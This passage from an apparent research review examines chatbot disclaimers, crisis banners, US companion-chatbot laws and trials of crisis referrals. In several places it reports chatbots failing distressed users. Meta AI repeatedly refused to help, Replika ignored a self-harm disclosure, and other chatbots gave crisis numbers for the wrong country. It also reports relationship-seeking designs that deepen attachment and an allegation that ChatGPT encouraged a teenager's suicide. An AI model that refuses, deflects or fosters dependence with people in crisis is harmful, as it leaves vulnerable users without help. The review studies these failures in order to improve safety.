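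Todkar also varied placement. The survey's 52 participants gave 378 ratings of short advisory texts that had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. They rated the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.23 for the small one, 3.40 for the bold one and 3.26 for the banner. The differences were not statistically significant. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, which suggests that people are poor judges of how much a disclaimer affects them. Todkar interprets the low score for top banners on AI-related texts (3.11) as evidence that users had stopped seeing them, but the score cannot support that because participants gave almost the same rating when there was no disclaimer.

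*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a disclaimer sends people to a professional. In the study, 115 people saw 15 invented chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, a rash or a child's fever. Seven of the answers had a disclaimer, and its effect on whether people intended to seek a second opinion was mixed across scenarios. Some disclaimers explained that the chatbot could not diagnose, while others told the user to consult a healthcare provider, which is a referral. Accuracy and tone also changed along with the disclaimer, and the analysis could not separate their effects. The study therefore gives little guidance on which wording would help, and it measured intentions rather than visits to a doctor.

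Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied, while descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising. In one of the experiments they reviewed, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, some people read ChatGPT's own disclaimer after a misleading article. Blanchard and colleagues report that the experiment's measures aimed at the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims.

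Nearly all the studies in their review measured whether people relied on the AI's answer, but few measured whether people had become sceptical or had checked it. When a disclaimer has no effect, it is therefore often unclear whether people missed it or read it and carried on. A pilot study by Schneider and Kharlamova (2025), in *Mind Over Machine*, suggests that visibility is part of the problem. When they made ChatGPT's disclaimer more noticeable, people took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own thinking. But Kıyak and colleagues displayed theirs prominently and found no change in decisions, so a more visible disclaimer may make people pause without changing what they decide.

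Eye-tracking could show whether people look at a chatbot's disclaimer, but the recent studies tested labels on news. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) measured attention to AI labels on news articles in a laboratory, with a sample from a university campus. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 60 Chinese high-school students as they read news and comments with a simple AI label, a detailed one or none. Even clear results from these studies would not show how often chatbot users see a disclaimer, because chatbot users also type and wait for answers as they read.

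The standard warning that AI can make mistakes tells most people something they already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked which phrases in sample notices they found helpful, they liked instructions to check the results and disliked reminders that AI can be wrong. The researchers, who work at Google and the Ad Council, advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell people what to do. Google has a commercial interest in shorter warnings, and people may not act on a phrase they like. Still, the advice fits Blanchard and colleagues' finding that specific cues look more promising than general ones. For someone in distress, a specific cue would be the name of a service they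 can contact at that moment.

### Disclaimers inside the reply

Users are more likely to notice a warning in the chatbot's reply than one at the edge of the screen, because the reply is the text they came to read. The warning interrupts the conversation only slightly. Users can still skim past it, particularly at the end of a long answer, and it scrolls out of view as the conversation continues. The company also depends on the model to write the warning each time.

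Medical disclaimers are now much less common in models' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 of them about mental health. Between February and April 2025, they put each question three times to models released from 2022 onwards. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

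| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer | Mental health answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% | 80.7% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% | 43.7% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | Nine models | 7.5% | 93.3% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% | 0% (GPT-4.5) |

The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. They give each model equal weight, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, accounted for most of the 2024 average. Nearly all the other models released that year were already close to zero. The starting point of 26.3% also comes from a single model. Comparing only OpenAI's models is fairer and shows an even steeper fall. On mental health questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer four times out of five, GPT-4 less than half the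 time and GPT-4.5 never.

Sharma and colleagues showed that models stopped describing themselves as unqualified, but not that they stopped recommending help. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician" as a disclaimer, so an answer that referred the user to a doctor could still score zero. They also sent the questions directly to the models, so their figures leave out the line under ChatGPT's text box and any crisis banner. The questions were ordinary health searches rather than statements from people in danger.

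Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win more trust, and so more use, as they compete for customers. Developers may also have seen less need for caution as their models improved. In a parallel test with medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that models with more accurate diagnoses included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). No direct evidence from inside a company supports either explanation.

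Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. There is better support for adapting the disclaimer than for including it in every answer. Users would become as used to a disclaimer in every answer as they are to the line under the text box, and the experiments on that line give little reason to expect much effect. If the disclaimer appeared mainly in serious cases, users could infer from it that their own case may be serious.

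### Crisis numbers for the wrong country

Even when the user notices a referral in the reply, it can also fail because the number doesn't work where they live. Hart, who is based in London, told several chatbots that he had been struggling and was having thoughts of hurting himself, and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate British resources the first time. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek pointed him to American lines, and some of them added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Earkick and Therachat, two apps made for emotional support, also pointed him to American lines.

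Other products gave no phone number at first. Replika's character ignored the disclosure, chatted about its own name, and offered British resources only when Hart repeated the request. Grok declined to engage but named an international suicide prevention association. Meta AI repeatedly refused to help. A Meta spokesman attributed this to a technical fault and said the company had since fixed it.

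Hart was one tester with one request, so his results don't show how often each product fails. But a larger study led by Wojciech Pichowicz found the same problem, Scienceline reports. Researchers sent messages of increasing suicide risk to 29 chatbots. Of the 23 that suggested emergency help, 18 first gave a number for another country. Most of those numbers were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Even when the researchers told the chatbots where they were, only just over half could supply the right number.

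The user can correct such an error by naming their country, and the chatbots that Hart tested responded well when he did. But Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at the health company Wayhaven, told Hart that people in acute distress may be unable to troubleshoot and may see a useless answer as another reason to feel hopeless. She recommends a short list of local services with direct links, including options to text or chat. If a product doesn't know the user's location, it can ask before it gives a number. Asking adds an exchange, so the chatbot could offer an international directory in the same message.

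Spoken referrals can be harder to act on than written ones. A journalist for CrisisTalk found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave the American crisis line's older, longer number, while its text chat gave 988. The old number still works, but it is much harder to remember after hearing it once. A spoken referral also has no link to press.

### Banners beside the conversation

The crisis banner avoids some of these problems because the company writes it in advance. In Claude, it comes from the separate detection system described earlier. According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the banner can also appear when someone asks how to help another person in distress. It offers phone, text or chat services for the user's location, supplied by ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis lines in more than 170 countries. A Claude user in Britain could therefore see an American number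 in the reply and a British one in the banner. Hart saw this kind of mismatch in Ash, a mental health app, when its reply gave the American 988 line while a pop-up box displayed the correct local resources.

Claude's banner also links to a safety plan from the non-profit Koko, which takes about five minutes to fill in. The plan is free and anonymous, needs no account and is available in nine languages. Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they are feeling steadier and to contact a crisis line if they are in danger now, so the banner often offers the plan when it is not the best time to write one. But the plan gives people something to do if they won't call, or while they wait for a crisis line to answer.

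ChatGPT's version is a small message with wording such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, it gives one-click access to local crisis lines, again through ThroughLine. Both what the user types and the pages they visit in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can trigger the message, so someone who reads about suicide may see it without writing anything to ChatGPT. Inflection AI also uses ThroughLine for its chatbot Pi, but under its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, Pi responds to the distress first and then directs the user to local help. Because three products rely on the same directory, an error in it could reach users of all three.

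A banner interrupts the user more than a fixed line does, because it appears suddenly and soon after the user has revealed something. But the user can keep typing, so ignoring it takes no effort. Web designers have known for decades that people overlook this kind of box. Benway and Lane named the phenomenon in *Banner Blindness* (1998). They asked people to find specific information on a website, and many missed the link when it was in a large, colourful banner, even though the banner was more conspicuous than the other links. People had learned that such boxes were usually advertisements, so they looked elsewhere.

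Like those searchers, a user in distress is focused on something else, in this case the reply they are waiting for. The banner may stand out because it is relevant to what they have just written. But users are likely to ignore a box that looks like a cookie notice or an upgrade offer, regardless of its wording.

Users can also miss the banner because of Claude's two-hour pause. Someone may dismiss the banner early in a conversation about a bad week and become suicidal 40 minutes later. No second banner will appear then, so only the model's reply can repeat the referral. The crisis line directory remains available on the web, but the user would have to remember it. Ending the pause early if the risk rose would cover this case, but only if the classifier could tell rising risk from a continuing conversation on the same subject. Tests of the ChatGPT Health banner show that a detection system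 can fail at much simpler distinctions.

Some people cannot see the banner. Anthropic's protocol applies to its consumer app, so people who use a Claude model inside another company's product depend on that company's safeguards. Someone talking to a chatbot by voice with the phone in a pocket will miss anything shown only on the screen.

### Pop-ups that the user must close

A pop-up blocks the conversation until the user responds. Character.AI's *Community Safety Updates* announced one that directs users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. Pop-ups are the hardest placement to miss, but also the most disruptive when they are wrong, because every false alarm halts a conversation. They can still fail if the user closes them by reflex.

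Even a pop-up that people have to acknowledge may not influence them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment with 669 writers who could edit a paragraph that AI had written for them. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing which version they preferred. Depending on the group, the pop-up warned of changes that writers tend to dislike, such as making their political opinions seem more extreme, or described changes they tend to accept. Without a pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either figure. The researchers conclude that writers probably didn't accept the AI's text out of ignorance, which suggests that people may know about a problem and still not think it worth acting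 on.

The largest study of blocking warnings, *Alice in Warningland* (2013), had more encouraging results. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt observed more than 25 million security warnings in ordinary use in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. These warnings fill the page and tell the user that a site may be dangerous or the connection may not be secure. Users dismissed about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. For insecure connections, they dismissed about a third of the warnings in Firefox but 70.2% in Chrome.

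The results showed that people do not ignore all security warnings, contrary to a common belief. They also suggest that design matters, since the two browsers were warning about much the same danger. Firefox required several clicks to continue and by default remembered the sites users had chosen to trust. Chrome required only one click but warned users again on their next visit. The two browsers also had different users, so the comparison cannot show how much any one of these features contributed to the gap.

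Those figures probably overstate what a crisis banner can achieve. A user who does nothing at a browser warning stays safe, and continuing to the dangerous site takes extra clicks. With a crisis banner, doing nothing means carrying on with the chat, and getting help takes effort, often including a conversation with a stranger. Users also learn of a danger from a browser warning, whereas someone thinking about suicide already knows they are in danger and may have heard of the crisis line. A pop-up could therefore make nearly everyone stop and look without leading many of them to call.

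Copying the browser's design would mean making users click several times before they can continue. That might keep them from a dangerous website, but in a crisis it would interrupt what may be the only conversation they are having. A less risky design would let users reach help in one click and return to the chat immediately.

### How attention fades

People pay less attention to a message when they see it repeatedly. This effect, called habituation, happens early and largely without a decision to ignore the message. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning and kept falling with further repetition. It fell much less when the warning looked different each time.

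The group went on to study behaviour, because a drop in brain activity doesn't prove that people will disregard a warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Anderson and colleagues combined brain scans with eye-tracking over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repeated exposure but partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less over the three weeks, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

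These findings are discouraging for a disclaimer that never changes, such as ChatGPT's. A daily user will have passed the sharpest decline on the first day. The disclaimer may still inform a new user, which is why Kelley and colleagues suggest that newcomers may need reminders more often than regular users.

Crisis banners are rarer, and only some people see them repeatedly. Most users will never see one, so the banner is new to a person whose first suicidal message triggers it. A novelist who spends eight hours with Claude on a story about suicide could see it about four times in a day, even with the two-hour pause between banners. So could someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years and writes about them often. Ignoring it does the novelist little harm, unless they later need it, but the person with long-standing suicidal thoughts is at real risk and would have learned to ignore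 the banner from seeing it so often.

Attention partly recovered overnight, which suggests that gaps longer than two hours between banners would preserve it better. But longer gaps would also leave more time in which a worsening crisis triggers no banner. Changing the banner's appearance avoids that trade-off. A company could vary the layout, or lead with a text service one day and the safety plan the next, while keeping the crisis line where people can find it. Keeping it easy to find matters more here than in the security studies, because a person in distress shouldn't have to search an unfamiliar box for a number. It is unknown whether such variation would work for crisis messages, because the experiments tested computer users doing ordinary tasks.

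### Missing figures on crisis banners

The companies could answer many of these questions from their own records. There appear to be no public figures on how many users see a chatbot's crisis banner, dismiss it or follow its links. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year and received 398,000 appeals. On suicide and self-harm, the hub links to the protocol, which contains no usage figures. OpenAI's page about ChatGPT's crisis messages has none either.

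A single click-through rate would be easy to misread. Suppose about 12% of flags are correct, as in the earlier invented example. If half of the correctly flagged users followed a link and nobody else did, the rate would be about 6%. The banner would seem to have failed, even though half of the people who needed it had used it. Dismissals are just as ambiguous, since a person may close the box after reading it and call the number from another phone.

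More useful figures would separate first banners from repeated ones, and flags triggered by personal statements from flags triggered by fiction. A company could also show users different versions of the banner at random and compare how many follow a link to help. Everyone would still be shown the crisis line, so the test would avoid the ethical problem of withholding help from people who may be in danger.

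## What does the law require, and do reminders that the chatbot is not human help?

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require a notice that the user is talking to a machine and a referral when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most of the twelve also make companies repeat the notice every few hours, at least for minors. There is almost no evidence on whether repeating the notice protects anyone, and two researchers argue that it could harm some isolated users.

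### New York's reminder every three hours

Since 5 November 2025, New York law has required companies to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the start of an interaction, stating that the user is not communicating with a human. This opening notice is required no more than once a day, but the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The rule covers adults and minors, and the notice can be spoken or written. The company must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm. If a user expresses either, the company must refer them to a crisis line or similar service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

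AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a companion as a system that simulates a human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about the user's personal life. The law exempts products designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. The maker of a general chatbot could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover it, even if some users treat the chatbot as a friend.

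The law sets no size or position for the notice. *New York AI Companion Models*, a compliance guide from PlainStamp, says the law requires bold capitals in at least 16-point type and a statement that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted text contains neither requirement, and both appear to come from an earlier bill.

The law also does not define when an interaction ends. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, counted a session as over after 30 minutes of inactivity. If a company used the same cutoff, someone who chatted for five hours in an evening with a half-hour break in the middle would see only the day's first notice.

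### California's rules for adults and minors

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes more products than New York's definition. But it requires less for adults, because a company has to tell them that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and it doesn't have to repeat the notice. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law does not explain how to apply this test. An earlier draft would have required a reminder every three hours for all users, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

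If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, every three hours, remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For users of any age, the company must have a protocol that includes a crisis referral, and must publish details of the protocol. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

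From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first report should cover 2026. The office will publish the data, providing the first regular public count of these messages. But a high count could reflect false alarms, and companies don't have to report how many users followed a link or contacted a crisis line.

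On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which rewrites the state's chatbot rules for minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

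The bill text on GovBuddy's tracking page, *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The replacement rules start on 1 July 2027. California therefore appears to require no repeated reminder for anyone during those six months, although the crisis referral and the basic notice remain.

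The replacement is stricter in most respects. A chatbot must periodically remind a child that it is AI, in suitable language, and the company must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human, sentient or capable of emotion. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. With these defaults, no child would have reached the old three-hour reminder. The time limits have no stated exception for a child in crisis, so a company would need to make sure help appears before the session closes.

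If companies find a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law's text lets them either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the text makes this one of two options. The law also requires usage reminders and disclosures that a child is likely to notice and understand. By 2028, companies must run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use the safety features. SB 243 and New York's reminder law require no such test.

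### The laws that start in 2027

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists how often each state requires the reminder. The list predates Hawaii's law and the changes in Adam's Law.

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
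| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No repeated reminder | Every three hours |

The reminder intervals do not appear to be based on any experiment. A few of the new laws require more for crisis referrals, and the laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon cover users who remain at risk after a referral.

New York has added a second law, this one for minors, which starts on 1 January 2027 and leaves the three-hour reminder in place. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits outputs suggesting to a minor that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions. It covers many general chatbots, and companies must apply it to every user unless they have established that the user is an adult. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

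The law could hinder suicide prevention by barring chatbots from using what a minor disclosed about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot might be unable to warn a child about peanuts because the child mentioned the allergy yesterday. On the same reading, it might have to disregard a teenager's account of an earlier suicide attempt, although past behaviour is the strongest predictor of risk. The law also restricts unsolicited questions about emotions. If a user hints at suicide, asking about it is arguably a direct response rather than an unsolicited question, but a cautious company might still train its chatbot not to ask.

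Some federal proposals would restrict chatbots, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but MultiState described comprehensive AI legislation as stalled in mid-2026. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the European Union's AI Act also has disclosure rules. People must be told by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, but the Act sets no schedule of reminders. This is closer to California's rule for adults than to New York's rule.

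No attorney general appears to have brought a public case under the companion laws. State officials have mostly relied on older consumer-protection, privacy and licensing laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Arizona, for instance, is suing OpenAI for allegedly deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety. Whether a small line of grey text counts as "clear and conspicuous" therefore remains untested.

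### Why lawmakers want the reminder

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores said that people know the companion is an AI but begin to treat it as if it had human emotions, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before it turns into attachment. The governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting, describes the purpose as interrupting extended use. Reducing attachment would prevent suicides only if less attached users were also less easily influenced by the chatbot or more willing to turn to other people.

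For Bores, the reminder is meant to break an emotional habit, whether or not users mistake the chatbot for a human. But users who see it repeatedly may stop paying attention to it. Researchers at the Uehiro Oxford Institute doubt that even a better-designed warning would overcome people's deep tendency to see a mind in a chatbot.

Good evidence shows that a chatbot's design affects attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking AI raised separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, by 6 percentage points. It raised the feeling of being understood by 10 points, and reliance and self-disclosure by between 2 and 3 points each. But the researchers changed the AI's behaviour throughout the conversation.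 A chatbot that shows a notice every three hours can be just as warm and attentive the rest of the time, so the result supports rules on chatbots' behaviour more than it supports reminders.

### The case against reminders

The main case against reminders is a February 2026 opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University. The article draws on earlier studies and does not report any test of a reminder.

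Their first argument is that users already know the chatbot is not human. Laestadius told Kokal, in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), that their own study of Replika users found people forming long friendships and romances with a chatbot they knew to be an AI. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a similar case, a Reddit post by someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. The user knew it was not human but still grieved when an update made it colder. These accounts show that knowing a chatbot is not human does not prevent attachment, but they don't show that reminders have no effect, because none of these users was randomly assigned to receive one.

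The researchers then argue that reminders could increase attachment. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo says that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding is known to strengthen closeness. If a reminder made users think about how the chatbot won't judge or tease them, they might confide more and become more attached.

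That last step is an inference, but the privacy risk they link to it is real. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan by Character.AI, then in bankruptcy, to sell the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A notice that the chatbot is not human does not tell users that other people may obtain what they write.

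They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Earlier research describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, reported feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" for lack of anyone else. That participant felt this without any reminder, and seems to have been at least as sad about having nobody to talk to as about talking to a machine. Such sadness is well documented, but it is unknown whether a reminder would deepen it or only coincide with it.

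In the most extreme case they raise, a reminder might prompt suicidal thoughts in an isolated person who wants to be with the chatbot. They point to a young person's final message, but one message cannot establish that a reminder played any part. Laestadius also told Kokal that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved erratically. That is a stronger reason for caution, though it concerns a sudden change in a companion's behaviour rather than a reminder. A character that broke off to say it was a machine would come closer to what upset those users than a notice in a separate box, which would not change the character's behaviour. New York's law permits both kinds of reminder.

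The two halves of the argument are in some tension. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, it is hard to see why a reminder would upset them or make them confide more. The most likely explanation is that the reminder makes them think about something they had set aside. But Bores relies on the same effect. A reminder strong enough to make someone sad might also weaken their attachment to the chatbot, so brief sadness would not by itself prove that the reminder had failed.

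Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish all reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotionally intense conversations, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. New York's law limits any pause to three hours, but a company could send the reminder early, during a calmer part of the conversation, and restart the three-hour period.

### Honesty, children and users with delusions

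One reply is that companies owe users the truth about what they are talking to, whether or not knowing it improves their health. Laestadius agrees that a chatbot should never lie about its status. This duty supports a notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever someone asks, but it gives little reason to repeat the notice to a user who has understood it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that chatbots reply warmly while being honest about not being human. It also advises against chatbots that express neediness or distress when users leave.

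The claim that users already know a chatbot is not human is also weaker for some groups. Replika's users had chosen a product advertised as an AI, and someone confused about what they were talking to would be unlikely to describe themselves as attached to a chatbot. Children may understand the word "AI" and still believe that a character misses them. Laestadius acknowledges that even adults can know a chatbot is not human and still feel that it is slightly sentient. A statement that the chatbot has no feelings might correct these users' mistake, but New York dropped that statement from its notice.

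People with delusions are a harder case. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, and says that a chatbot which detects signs of psychosis should stop mirroring delusions and direct the user to human support. The second proposal seems more important. A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, so a notice is unlikely to dislodge it, especially if the chatbot agrees with it for the rest of the conversation. Someone with dementia may forget that they are talking to a chatbot, so a reminder would be more informative, but it could also make them repeat an unwelcome discovery.

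### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have tested not-human reminders or break reminders on chatbot users. The nearest trial assigned people to chat daily with Replika or play word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the trial, reports 183 participants and no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted connection more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. This fits the lawmakers' belief that seeing the chatbot as human matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign how human it seemed, so the link may come from differences between the people.

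The trial also gives some reason to doubt that companion chatbots are habit-forming for everyone. In a survey four weeks after it ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) who had kept playing the word games, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). But the researchers had told these people to chat, whereas the laws are aimed more at people who seek out a companion and use it for hours.

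For break reminders, the closest research concerns short-video apps. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared gradual interruptions with the screen-time reminders those apps already use, and measured how long people took to stop scrolling. In 13.7% of cases, the next session began within five minutes. Some participants may have come back quickly to earn more money from the study, but because people can return so soon, a trial of break reminders should measure use over the rest of the day as well as how long people take to stop.

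### A trial that would settle the matter

A useful trial would randomly assign users of a companion chatbot to one of four groups. All would see a notice at the start. The first group would see nothing more, the second would see a not-human reminder every three hours, and the third would see a break reminder that did not mention machines. The fourth would see the not-human reminder at a calmer moment within the same three hours. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the reminder's wording has an effect beyond the interruption itself. Everyone would still get crisis referrals.

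The trial would have to run for months, because a reminder's effect may fade after the first week. It should measure suicidal ideation, whether users noticed the reminder, how attached they felt, how much they confided and how often they saw other people. The researchers should decide in advance to analyze isolated users separately, since an average could hide harm to a few people if most benefited. The first group could not legally include New Yorkers, but adults in California could take part.

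Attachment would be fairly easy to study. To detect a 6-point difference in separation distress between two groups, a trial would need about 270 people in each, assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting harm is far more demanding. For a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

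This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, and reminders raised the share to 0.18%, the trial would need about 287,000 people in each group. A university could run the attachment study, but only a company with very many users could rule out a rise of that size.

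Companies can already run such experiments. In the field experiment on a chatbot platform, giving the AI a more relational persona raised the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. A company could test a reminder the same way, although a trial that might increase suicidal thoughts would need ethical approval and an independent board able to stop it early. Laestadius argues that companies should open their data to outside researchers and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are. Otherwise, a company that profits from long sessions would have a reason to publish only a result showing that reminders do harm.

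## Do people who see a crisis message contact a crisis line?

Most people who see a crisis message don't contact a crisis line soon afterwards. Chatbot companies don't publish how many of their users do, so the evidence comes mainly from a peer-support app, a helpline's website, a survey app and Google searches. In these studies, the share of people who then sought help ranged from none to almost half, depending on who took part and what the researchers counted.

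Several of the studies tested a barrier message, a short text that prompts users to say why they would not contact a crisis line and then responds to that reason. Someone who fears the police, for example, might read that crisis lines very rarely send them.

### A 23% increase on the Koko app

The most encouraging result comes from Koko, an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see the problem differently. People posted and replied by messaging a bot, which makes Koko more like a chatbot than a website is. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied people who joined in August and September 2017. A classifier, backed by human moderators for uncertain cases, flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. Most of those who confirmed a crisis reported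 suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but some reported an eating disorder or abuse.

All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 in the control group then carried on using the app. The bot asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest could open a menu of common reasons for not using a crisis service, with a short reply to each.

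The bot later asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. People typically answered about 11 hours after seeing the list. Of those who answered, 48.9% of the barrier-message group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23%.

Only 652 of the 1,580 people (41%) answered. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of about one person in 23. The people who didn't answer were slightly more likely to be at high risk, although that difference may be due to chance.

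The researchers had no records from the services, so it is unclear what people meant when they said they had tried one. Only about 5% of each group named a suicide hotline. More people named a text line (18.5% with the barrier message and 14.4% without), and for nearly a fifth the service is unknown. Of the people who had told the bot it had flagged them by mistake, 40.7% later said they had used a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues infer that some of them had denied a real crisis, but people may instead have counted looking at a service's page as trying it. In that case both groups' figures are too high, though the difference between them could still be real.

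The trial also cannot separate the effect of the replies from the effect of the question, because asking people how likely they are to do something may itself make them more likely to do it. The researchers acknowledge this, and they found that neither which reasons people opened nor how many they opened predicted who used a service. Morris had a commercial interest in the result because he co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company.

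### No extra clicks on a Dutch helpline's website

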